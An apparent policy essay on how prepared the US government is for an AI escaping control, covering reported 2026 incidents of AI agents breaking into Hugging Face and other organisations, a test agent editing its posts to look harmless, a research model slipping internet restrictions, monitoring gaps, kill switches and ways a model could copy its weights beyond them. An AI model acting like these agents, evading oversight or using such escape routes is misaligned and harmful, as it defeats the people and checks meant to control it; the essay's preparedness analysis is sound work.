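The rival in Davidson's scenario has to build its weapons before the authorities notice. This would be difficult for a company that needed hundreds of thousands of drones, because it would have to buy scarce components, hire workers and test weapons somewhere, and its suppliers would know they had a large new customer. If its factories were slower, everyone involved would have to keep quiet for longer.

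Official secrecy might make this easier for a group inside the government. Officials boasted publicly about Replicator, another Pentagon drone program, yet some members of Congress found it hard to get information about what it was buying, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). This suggests that outsiders could struggle to tell an ordinary classified program from an illegitimate one, though it doesn't mean anyone misused Replicator's money.

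Software is the easiest thing to hide, because a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever it is running. Software is also where Davidson's argument best fits a dangerous AI, which could attack through computer networks without a factory. Network defences can become useless in a day if an attacker finds a way around them. In that kind of conflict, the most important delay is how long the military takes to get current AI tools and learn to use them.

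### How fast the Pentagon gets AI

That delay can be short. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Google a $200 million contract for AI, and in December it launched GenAI.mil, a secure platform where its staff can use commercial AI models. Hegseth promised it would help them do research, format documents and analyse video, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be available on the platform.

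TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* reports that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil within five months, over 40% of the roughly 3 million military and civilian staff it serves. They had sent tens of millions of prompts, an average of fewer than 80 each, or at most about one every two days. Many of them may only have tried it out.

GenAI.mil arrived quickly because companies had already developed the models and the Pentagon only had to make them available safely. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become "AI-first" and published a strategy with seven projects meant to produce results in months. According to Abou-Elias and Hartung, the strategy includes open-ended contracts that should let military systems take in the latest technology within weeks. If the Pentagon could keep the delay to one month, its effective lag would be only two and a half years even with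 a 30-fold speed-up.

However, most people on GenAI.mil probably use it for office work. Hunting a hostile AI through a network takes trained specialists and tools they have practised with, and signing up a million new users doesn't provide either.

### Replicator and the new drone command

The Pentagon has been slower to acquire drones than chatbots. It announced its Replicator initiative in August 2023, when observers estimated that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 cheap drones a month. The aim was to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops with "multiple thousands" of drones and other uncrewed systems by August 2025. To pay for them, the Pentagon asked to move $300 million from other programs, obtained another $200 million from Congress and requested $500 million more for 2025. Some of the drones it chose, such as the Switchblade 600, were already in production.

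Only hundreds had arrived by the deadline, though the exact number is classified. T.S. Allen, who directed the first part of Replicator, said his team had supplied hundreds and that "thousands more on contract" were still coming off the production line when he left that summer, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025). Officials had been much more positive in public. Hegseth told Congress in June 2025 that the program had made "enormous strides", as Responsible Statecraft notes.

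In October 2023 the defence analyst Bill Greenwalt told Congress that the Pentagon's procurement system could meet Replicator's deadlines only in very limited cases, and only outside the normal rules. Replicator did miss its deadline, but hundreds of drones in two years is still much faster than the ordinary process, in which two years may be just enough to get a new program into the budget.

Replicator's supporters say its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology, according to The Washington Times (2025). Later deliveries partly support this. In 2026 the Pentagon sent Central Command more than 1,300 attack drones, over 100 uncrewed vessels and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, at a cost of $782 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DRPM-UxS Fielded $782M in Drones, Counter-UAS to CENTCOM*. The war with Iran probably contributed to these deliveries at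 least as much as any lesson from Replicator. If so, the deliveries are modest evidence that slow governments speed up in an emergency.

The next step is meant to be an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. The headquarters would be led by a four-star officer and bring together the military's scattered drone efforts. Companies would work directly with military units, and results from competitions, exercises and combat would decide which products get more money, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. An internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial capability, with a choice of commander due to reach the president by 7 January, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

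The president can create the command and tell Congress afterwards, but the Senate has to confirm its commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need a new law. A Senate committee has proposed a similar command with weaker purchasing powers, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The title of Defense Daily's December article, *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*, suggests that the proposal could still fail. The memo's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

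A year is quick for setting up a major headquarters. The command would be able to choose drones faster and drop bad ones sooner, though it couldn't do much by itself about a shortage of motors. The command is for using autonomous weapons, and its announced mission doesn't cover an AI that has escaped its operators' control.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an intelligence report circulated among American forces saying that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. That September, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that an AI chatbot had produced the error.

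The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as an official intelligence report, and sent it out. Officials looked closely at the evidence only after aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board, according to Ynetnews' summary of CNN's reporting, *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*. They then called off the operation.

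CNN relied on four anonymous sources, one of whom said the intelligence report "almost started a war". Central Command didn't immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN couldn't establish what the ship was really carrying. It also couldn't establish whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or a government one, so there is no good reason to blame GenAI.mil in particular.

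The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. Officers are used to trusting documents in that format, and the neat layout hid the fact that nobody had properly checked the claim. Officials told CNN that different parts of the military use different AI tools under inconsistent instructions, with no common rules for verifying their output. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which studies technology and national security, thought the chatbot "probably shouldn't have been used" in that way, according to The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*.

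More checking by people would help, but people check less as they get used to AI. Defense One (2026) describes research at the Wharton business school finding that chatbot users spend less and less time examining the answers, and follow even answers they know are wrong. Veteran intelligence officials had a similar worry about younger analysts, and said AI was increasing the pressure to publish quickly.

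Three senior Democratic senators have asked for independent investigations of the ship incident and of an American strike on Minab, in Iran, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The strike hit a primary school on the first day of the war and killed 157 people, according to UN investigators. AI's role is less clear. In March, Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reported that sources blamed people. Bloomberg reported that the military's review had found outdated intelligence, flawed imagery and too much reliance on Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system. Both accounts could be true, since people decide how much to rely on such a system.

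Slower procurement might have prevented the ship incident, but so might a rule requiring someone to check the original evidence before armed troops board a foreign ship. Officials eventually made that check, and it seems to have taken very little time compared with the years the Pentagon spends on requirements and budgets. The Pentagon can buy AI quickly and still be slow to act on its output, at least when a mistake could start a war.

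### Defence and dependence

An AI attack could move faster than human analysts can read. Lyngaas reports in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that during the war with Iran, AI tools went through satellite images and intercepted communications far faster than any person could. Similar tools could help specialists look for copies of a hostile AI in network records. If the military refused to use them until it had removed every fault, it would have outdated defences against a current AI, which is the danger Davidson describes.

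But in an emergency, the military might have to do any of the tasks it hands to AI without that help. Until early 2026 Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified work, according to Fortune (2026), and the military kept using it in the war even after the president ordered the government to stop, with six months to phase it out. If the dangerous AI were a version of the model the military relied on, officials would have to investigate it with a tool they could no longer trust. Using several companies' models would help, though models trained in similar ways could share some of the same faults.

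Responding to a hostile AI might also disable the military's own AI. If officials shut down part of a cloud provider to contain the hostile system, they could cut off their own analysts' tools. Davidson's proposal to automate procurement has a similar weakness, because an AI that had escaped control might influence what the military bought to fight it.

Relying on AI is safest where people can still do the work without it, even if more slowly. The Pentagon could test its staff cheaply by switching off the AI tools partway through exercises. Skills fade when people stop using them, so it would have to repeat these tests every year or so.

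## Noticing an AI emergency, finding its source and deciding what to do

Before anyone can use a weapon or a network tool against a dangerous AI, someone has to notice it, work out where it came from and convince the president's advisers that the danger is real. The incidents of July 2026 were the first serious test of these steps, and most of the people involved worked for companies.

### Who noticed in July 2026

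Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the break-in by OpenAI's agents, so Hugging Face raised the alarm before OpenAI did, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Hugging Face ended the attack two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

OpenAI took longer, although it was running the agents. The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July. The next day, a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, it connected that activity to the break-in, told Hugging Face and took its first steps to contain the agents.

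Some of the signs may have appeared much earlier. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), cites a later disclosure by OpenAI that its agents had worked together in early May to plan the attack.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed sooner when agents misbehaved in its own tests. According to its *Incident Report*, the misbehaviour began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July that let staff stop the runs within an hour. AISI admits it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It later counted 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 of them by one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The attempt to plant malicious code in a software project failed because the project's outside maintainer rejected it.

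Anthropic's cases took the longest to discover. According to IST, the company searched the records of 141,006 test runs after the news about Hugging Face and found three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations. The earliest dated from April.

Fortune (2026) dates the start of the Hugging Face break-in to 9 July, which gives these approximate times:

| Incident | Who noticed | Time until they noticed | Time they then needed to stop it |
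|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in, at the victim | Hugging Face | Two days | Two days |
| Hugging Face break-in, at the developer | OpenAI | Ten days | One day |
| AISI's tests | AISI's security team | Up to three days | One hour |
| Anthropic's tests | Anthropic, searching old records | At least three months for the earliest | None, as the runs had ended |

In each case, noticing the agents took at least as long as stopping them. OpenAI and AISI could stop their agents quickly because the agents were running on computers the two organisations controlled. An AI with copies on other people's machines would give defenders more chances to notice it, but would be much harder to stop. The agents seem to have been trying to finish a test rather than to avoid attention, although one of AISI's agents, after someone challenged it, edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. An AI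 that set out to hide might go unnoticed for much longer.

In Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Chris Krebs, who led CISA during the first Trump administration, says security chiefs should know whether they could spot an AI inside their network and whether they could shut it down fast. OpenAI did much worse at spotting its own AI than at shutting it down.

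None of these accounts mentions a US agency, or any country's armed forces, helping to notice or stop the agents. AISI is part of the British government, but it was dealing with its own tests. US officials reacted afterwards. A House subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told the company to preserve its records. According to MeriTalk, Pete Waterman, who directs the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, warned that companies unable to respond to AI attacks at machine speed shouldn't be selling to the government.

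The July incidents are very weak evidence of how well the US government would respond to an emergency. The companies managed without the agencies, so the agencies' absence doesn't show that they would fail. The incidents are much better evidence of how late AI developers can be in noticing what their own systems are doing.

### Who would tell the government

Somani and colleagues described this weakness a year earlier, in their July 2025 RAND report on preparing for loss of control. They found that detection relied on tests before a model's release and on monitoring by its developer, with few independent checks. Models may behave differently in tests than in use, and developers can't monitor every copy of a model that anyone can download. Governments and companies also had no shared view of which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs mattered most.

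The 2026 incidents support the concern about developers' monitoring. They are a little more encouraging about ordinary cybersecurity, because AISI's general monitoring caught its agents. Somani and colleagues thought ordinary cybersecurity was essential but possibly insufficient. Hugging Face relied heavily on AI-based defences, and IST points out that an organisation with weaker defences could easily have suffered more damage.

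Somani and colleagues recommended that AI developers write procedures for passing a warning upwards and practise them regularly. They wanted governments to protect employees who speak up and to consider making companies report serious incidents.

The federal government is still considering compulsory reporting. On 4 October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new AI task force, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force, which Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report, and its charter reportedly proposes examining whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

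Such a duty might have made little difference in July, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and OpenAI went public on 21 July, only a day after connecting its agents to the break-in. The duty would matter more if a company had noticed an incident and preferred to keep quiet.

A company that wants to warn the government also has to know whom to call. For civilian networks, the obvious contact is CISA, which runs cyber defence for most civilian agencies and advises the operators of critical infrastructure. Its workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 at the last reported count, according to MeriTalk's *Mullin*, a June 2026 article about the homeland security secretary's plans for the agency.

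In March 2026, a funding dispute shut down much of CISA's parent department, the Department of Homeland Security, and only about 40% of CISA's staff kept working. Nick Andersen, the acting director, told Congress that six technical experts had resigned in a single day and that CISA's ability to respond to new incidents might suffer, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Loses Workers as DHS Shutdown Drags On, Acting Director Says*.

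In May, an industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat information with (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Other sources said CISA had played a secondary role in the government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills.

The administration has since started hiring again. By 25 November CISA had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more in the coming months, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. If all these hires were in addition to the 2,389 employees and nobody else left, CISA would have about 3,000 employees, still fewer than in January 2025. But the administration's 2027 budget proposal would eliminate about 867 positions, according to MeriTalk's *Trump's CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over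 Budget Cuts, AI Threats*.

The hiring is mild evidence that the government changes its priorities when a threat grows. It is also evidence that the change takes a long time, since about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearances in September, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. In an AI emergency, CISA's total size would probably matter less than whether it had a few dozen people who understood AI agents, which the published figures don't cover.

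### Whose AI is it?

To attribute an attack that may have come from an AI, investigators have to find out whether an AI carried it out, whose AI it was, and whether anyone told it to attack.

By 16 July Hugging Face knew that an autonomous agent had carried out the whole attack. It eventually reconstructed about 17,600 of the agent's actions, most of which had failed. But it didn't know whose agent it was until OpenAI got in touch on 20 July. The decisive evidence was on OpenAI's computers, as were the instructions showing that nobody had ordered the attack.

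A government would face the same problem. There are few enough leading AI companies that officials could call all of them and ask them to search their records. That would probably work if the AI came from a company that was willing to look and had kept good records. It wouldn't help much if the AI was a modified copy of a freely available model, or if it came from a foreign laboratory that denied involvement.

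Investigators may also have trouble with their own tools. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude models. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards, which couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers, blocked the requests. The team switched to GLM 5.2, a freely available Chinese model that it could run on its own computers.

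Governments can avoid this by making arrangements in advance. AISI already has permission from AI developers to switch off some of their models' safeguards for testing. An American agency would want similar permission for investigations in place before a crisis began, since negotiating it afterwards could waste a day or more.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

Delays in finding the source of an AI emergency are dangerous because leaders may retaliate against the wrong enemy. Smith and colleagues explored that danger in Robot Insurgency, a RAND exercise in which participants played the president's security advisers. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025.

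The four groups were very different. The third had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Everyone in the fourth was a current or former government official, and three had held very senior posts. Across all four runs, the players included former deputy secretaries, civil servants and a few military officers.

In the first stage, someone has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players wanted very different things depending on whom they suspected:

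- If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would head off further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan.
- If terrorists were responsible, they thought they might need a broad international coalition, preferably including China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and keep the AI from spreading.

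The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking China to cooperate closely on computer networks. Players in every run therefore wanted better ways to analyse and attribute AI attacks quickly.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. Officials could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised and prepare to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. These steps would give investigators more time. But the players said that fear of further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action, so officials in a real crisis might not keep waiting for evidence.

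In the second stage, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents are responsible and are now taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

Players in all four runs wanted to strike back at the AI but weren't sure how. They wanted to shut down the machines most at risk but doubted the government could do it. They didn't know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They wanted a ready-made plan for finding, tracking and shutting down infected systems, but believed the United States had neither thought one through nor built the means to carry it out. All four groups also thought a private channel to Beijing would help, if officials set it up before the crisis.

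Players found it harder to agree on how to deal with the public. In the two groups that discussed it, some wanted to encourage civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others thought this would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

A two-hour exercise can't establish what the government is able to do. The players had no time to prepare and no real staff to consult, and a plan may exist even if they hadn't heard of it. RAND says it invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. It doesn't mention the Department of Homeland Security, which includes CISA and whose staff would know most about the existing civilian plans, or AI companies, whose staff would know most about shutting down a model.

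RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs, and its analysts picked out the main findings from notes. The agreement between such different groups gives the main findings some support, but 50 people discussing the same invented crisis aren't a representative sample of officials.

The exercise's biggest limitation is that players were told in the second stage that AI agents were responsible, so it did not test whether investigators could find that out within a week. At Hugging Face, it took nine days from the start of the compromise on 11 July to identify the agents' owner, even though the owner was a cooperative American company. A deadly attack on Los Angeles would attract far more investigators, who might work faster, but they would also be under much greater pressure to blame someone.

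### Who would advise the president

In a crisis, the president would normally get advice through the National Security Council (NSC), which brings together the heads of the main departments. The national security adviser coordinates that advice. Marco Rubio currently holds that job and is also secretary of state, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. During an attack that might have come from China, he would have to coordinate the departments' advice while handling diplomacy with Beijing.

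The White House also has an Office of the National Cyber Director, with a few dozen staff. Its job is to coordinate cyber policy, but an article in Lawfare argued that it didn't seem to be doing this for AI risks. In November 2026, after a series of technology outages, the administration replaced the office's director, Sean Cairncross. It nominated Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to succeed him.

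A few days later the White House announced that it would put its cyber teams, including that office, under the NSC and the Homeland Security Council. It gave no completion date, according to EdexLive's *White House plans cyber overhaul, expands hiring*. A combined team might well decide faster than several competing offices. Until the reorganisation is finished, though, officials could be unsure who should do what in a crisis.

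In June, the president issued his main directive on AI and national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Its public text doesn't put any agency in charge of responding to an AI that has escaped its operators' control. It defines "AI incident response" as preparing for, detecting and recovering from degraded performance or lost data, but doesn't use the term again. An AI that performed well while pursuing the wrong aim would fit that definition poorly. The memorandum also called for a classified annex within 90 days, which may assign responsibilities that the public text leaves out.

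The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The aim is reasonable: to stop a supplier from cutting off the military during a war. But the provision could cause trouble in an emergency if the dangerous AI were a model that the military also used. Its developer might not be able to switch off the military's copies, and someone in the government would have to decide quickly whether to do so.

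Responsibility is clearest on the government's most sensitive networks. According to ExecutiveGov's *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy*, General Joshua Rudd, as director of the National Security Agency, can issue emergency directives to the agencies that run military and classified systems and recommend how to respond to incidents on those systems. The NSA also has an AI Security Center and some of the government's best technical staff.

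Rudd's other organisation, Cyber Command, would be the natural choice for attacking copies of an AI on machines abroad, but the June memorandum doesn't mention it. There are also no good public figures for how many people at Cyber Command or the NSC could work on a rogue AI.

Most commercial networks are outside Rudd's control, and the FBI and CISA would be responsible for them. The Treasury and the Commerce Department would also have some of the relevant knowledge, because both have helped assess what new AI models can do. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from June 2026, warns that these roles are likely to keep changing. Six months before the guide appeared, the Treasury had hardly any part in AI policy, but by June it was leading a new effort to use AI to find and fix software flaws.

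### What Congress has asked the Pentagon to do

Congress has told the Pentagon to think about very advanced AI, though mainly as a tool that American forces or their enemies might use. The annual defence authorisation act that became law in December 2025 required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) puts the deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in charge of the committee and requires it to meet at least every three months.

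The committee must forecast how AI will develop, including artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. It must also write a policy for reducing the risks of such systems and consider how commanders could override them. These duties are relevant to loss of control, but only for AI that the Pentagon itself uses.

The law's provisions on outside threats cover how adversaries might use advanced AI and how to defend against that use. They would not cover an AI that had escaped from an American company with no adversary behind it. The committee could still study that case, because its instructions on risk are broad. Its report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the law that created it expires at the end of that year.

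Other parts of the same act have similar limits. Section 1533 creates a team to assess the AI models the Pentagon uses and requires it to assess the major systems by 2028. According to Lawfare, Section 6601 directs the National Security Agency's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states. That could stop an enemy from stealing a dangerous model, but the July agents got out without such help.

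In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) published a proposed amendment to the next defence bill that would have given the Pentagon an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" to study and prepare for the national security implications of artificial general intelligence. The initiative would be a natural place to plan for an AI with no human commander.

### The missing plan

Equipment is the smallest problem at this stage. Hugging Face and AISI caught the agents with monitoring they already had. RAND's players first wanted better analysis, though they also asked for secure communications, which the Pentagon could buy more easily than most weapons.

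Knowledge is a bigger problem, because most of the people who understand advanced AI work for companies. The government has started to address this. The June memorandum ordered officials to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts, and a federal recruitment program called Tech Force has hired nearly 500 engineers in less than a year. Most experts at American AI companies would probably help in an emergency if the government asked, but officials would have to know whom to call, and the experts might need security clearances before they could see the evidence.

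The government is weakest at planning, including deciding who has the authority to lead. A good plan would name the person in charge and the contacts at each AI company, and set how certain officials must be before they accuse another country or shut down a network. Gruetzemacher's ladder of increasingly harsh measures also works only if someone can authorise each step. Legal powers over companies are a separate problem, but even a president with all the powers he needed could lose days deciding which agency should use them.

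Somani and colleagues found no agreed threshold for declaring an emergency. Since then, the Institute for Security and Technology has proposed warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, when corrective measures no longer work. It put the July incidents at level 2. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm, so waiting until then to alert the president seems rather late. Officials could argue for a long time about where to set the threshold, and they should do so before a crisis.

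*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) urged the federal government to prepare for loss of control using methods from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. In June 2024, CISA held a four-hour exercise with more than 50 AI experts from governments and companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft (Axios, *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). In 2025, IST ran two exercises about a loss of control at an AI company and concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind what AI could do.

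European governments are practising too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes sessions in which senior German, Dutch and French officials played cabinet ministers facing an AI crisis. Such exercises are cheap and can show officials what they don't know, but they do much less good if nobody then writes down who will do what.

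Sceptics have a better argument here than they do with late frigates, because engineering problems can't explain the delay. A small team could write a first plan in a few months without a shipyard or new technology. But the White House, Congress and the AI companies are at least as responsible for the failure as the Pentagon.

Mobilisation can't easily make up for a slow initial response. Money and public alarm could bring in thousands of people within months, but the most useful decisions may come in the first few days, while the AI is still on computers that its developer controls. If the developer takes ten days to notice and officials then spend a week arguing about China, copies of the AI may already be running somewhere else.

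## What could physically or digitally stop a dangerous AI

Stopping an out-of-control AI may take less than a minute and do hardly any damage if it is still on its operator's machines. If it has spread around the world, the proposals include exploding nuclear weapons high above the ground, and even that might not work.

### Ending the job

The simplest way to stop an AI is to stop running the model. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a system for this called Control Room. Every research job at the company has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing any output. If someone has ordered the job to stop, the software produces nothing. The order takes at most 35 seconds to work, because recent permissions are stored to cope with the number of requests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI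 Model Work*.

The kill switch works without the job's cooperation. The job's own code may keep running, but it gets nothing more from the model, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. If Control Room breaks down, every request fails, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*.

A switch like this could have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July. They used exposed logins to get into at least four public services, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It’s time for a kill switch* (2026), but the model behind them was running on OpenAI's computers.

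The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to stop the job, and that decision can take much longer. In September an OpenAI research model got through a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and they became unsure whether it was supposed to. Someone shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

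OpenAI already had a rule that should have prevented most of that delay. Under the rule, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), staff who receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and should otherwise pause the activity. Control Room makes a pause easier to carry out, but people or monitoring software still have to order it.

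OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. If staff had taken another 30 minutes to decide and everything had worked, they could have stopped the agents more than 29 hours before they breached Hugging Face. However, an attack is easier to catch when the system's designers have already studied it. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026).

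An operator's switch also works only on the operator's machines. If an AI copied its weights (the numbers that make up the model) to a rented server, the copy could run on software that never contacts Control Room. Other companies could still limit what the copy could do. The software firm MuleSoft, for example, sells a product that blocks the credentials an agent needs. That protects MuleSoft's customers but wouldn't stop the AI from running.

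### Cutting off networks and power

Operators can also disconnect the machines from the outside world. Since July OpenAI has rebuilt its research systems so that it can train its most advanced models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually try to break out, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Isolation can fail too, since the September escape happened after the company had begun tightening these controls. In August OpenAI also reported that the new security requirements had caused expensive delays to its research.

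If isolation fails, someone can turn off the electricity. Data centres usually have backup generators, so cutting grid power isn't enough. When Iranian drones struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in March, emergency crews cut both the main power and the generators, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility* (2026). Most countries would need soldiers for this only if somebody was defending the building.

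A power cut stops an AI without erasing it. Copies stay on the disks, and engineers would have to remove them before switching the machines back on. They would also want to know whether the AI had copies elsewhere. If they weren't sure, cutting power to a small site would still be sensible, because being wrong would do little harm.

Shutting down a commercial data centre can cause wide disruption, because one building may serve thousands of customers. On 20 October 2026, a power problem at a single Google site in London affected 38 services and disrupted banking apps, court video links and deliveries, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). If an AI had spread through several data centres, authorities might have to shut down a whole cloud region, a group of data centres that a provider runs in one part of the world.

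A series of accidents in November gives some idea of what losing whole networks would cost:

- On 11 November a fault at Microsoft interrupted email, its Teams meeting software and other services for about a day. CityNews, which dates the start to 12 November, reports problems in 74 countries and territories. Canadian hospitals lost email, and the outage also affected Australia's federal police and the Japanese government.
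- On 13 November a network failure at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped nearly all departing flights in the United States for more than four hours.
- On 16 November a software bug at the bank JPMorgan Chase delayed payments.
- On 17 November the NSA lost an internal network that it uses for classified communications.

KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* reports that the government and the companies say there is no evidence that these outages were linked or that an attack caused any of them. Microsoft ruled out AI agents as the cause of its failure. The outages are useful here only as examples of what people lose when networks stop working.

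The FAA failure stopped flights for only an afternoon, but airlines cancelled more than 18,000 flights over three days, according to The Korea Times' *US air travel largely back to normal as funding fight brews* (2026). A consultancy put the cost to travellers at more than $1.9 billion (Mathews, 2026, *Nationwide Ground Stop Cost Travelers Nearly $2 Billion*). A broker estimated that the four largest airlines stood to lose another $345 million in earnings.

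It also shows how hard it is to predict the effects of changing a network. Engineers replaced a router in Arkansas, a job they had done thousands of times. This set off a fault in another router in Texas, which flooded air traffic centres across the country with data. Two days later officials still didn't know the underlying cause, according to Khaleej Times' *US air travel disruptions continue into third day; over 5,200 flights affected* (2026). People disconnecting networks in a hurry to contain an AI would probably cause unexpected failures, including in systems they needed for the response.

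Defensive work can also disrupt the networks it is meant to protect. Jay Clayton, the intelligence director, said the NSA's network failed to come back properly after staff patched a security hole. The NSA would be one of the agencies responding to an AI attack.

Still, these losses are small beside the harm that would justify shutting down a cloud region. Stopping an AI that is taking over factories would be well worth two billion dollars. But that is a lot to lose to a false alarm, and officials might have to decide before they know whether the threat is real.

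### Bombing a data centre

Iran has shown that a military attack can put a large commercial data centre out of action. In early March 2026 its drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in the UAE, and a drone that landed near a third facility, in Bahrain, damaged it too, according to Fortune (2026). This was the first time military action had disrupted a major American technology company's data centre, according to GDN Online's *Amazon cloud units data centres in Bahrain, UAE damaged in drone strikes*. The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and water from the firefighting did further damage.

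Cloud providers normally protect customers by spreading their data over several "availability zones", each made up of one or more data centres. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) points out that this protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once. In April, AWS lost a second zone in its Bahrain region, and the whole region became unavailable.

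In September, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS said it still couldn't restore access to its Bahrain data centers or to one of its three zones in the UAE, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Some customers lost data permanently, according to Markovic (2026), *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE but gave no date for reopening, and it promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

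Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings did. AWS had advised them to move after the first Bahrain zone failed in March, and most had moved to other regions before the second one failed. Others later restored their systems from backups.

A few drones were enough to stop the machines, and AWS tried everything it could to recover the data stored only there, so an AI with no other copies might be lost permanently. But most customers' software survived because there was a copy elsewhere, and an AI could also copy itself. AWS's customers had about a month between the two failures in Bahrain. An AI that expected an attack might need only hours to make a copy, depending on its size and network connection.

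American forces could certainly destroy a few dozen large, undefended buildings, even with missile stocks depleted by the war with Iran. But they would have to know which buildings to hit and hit them all at nearly the same time.

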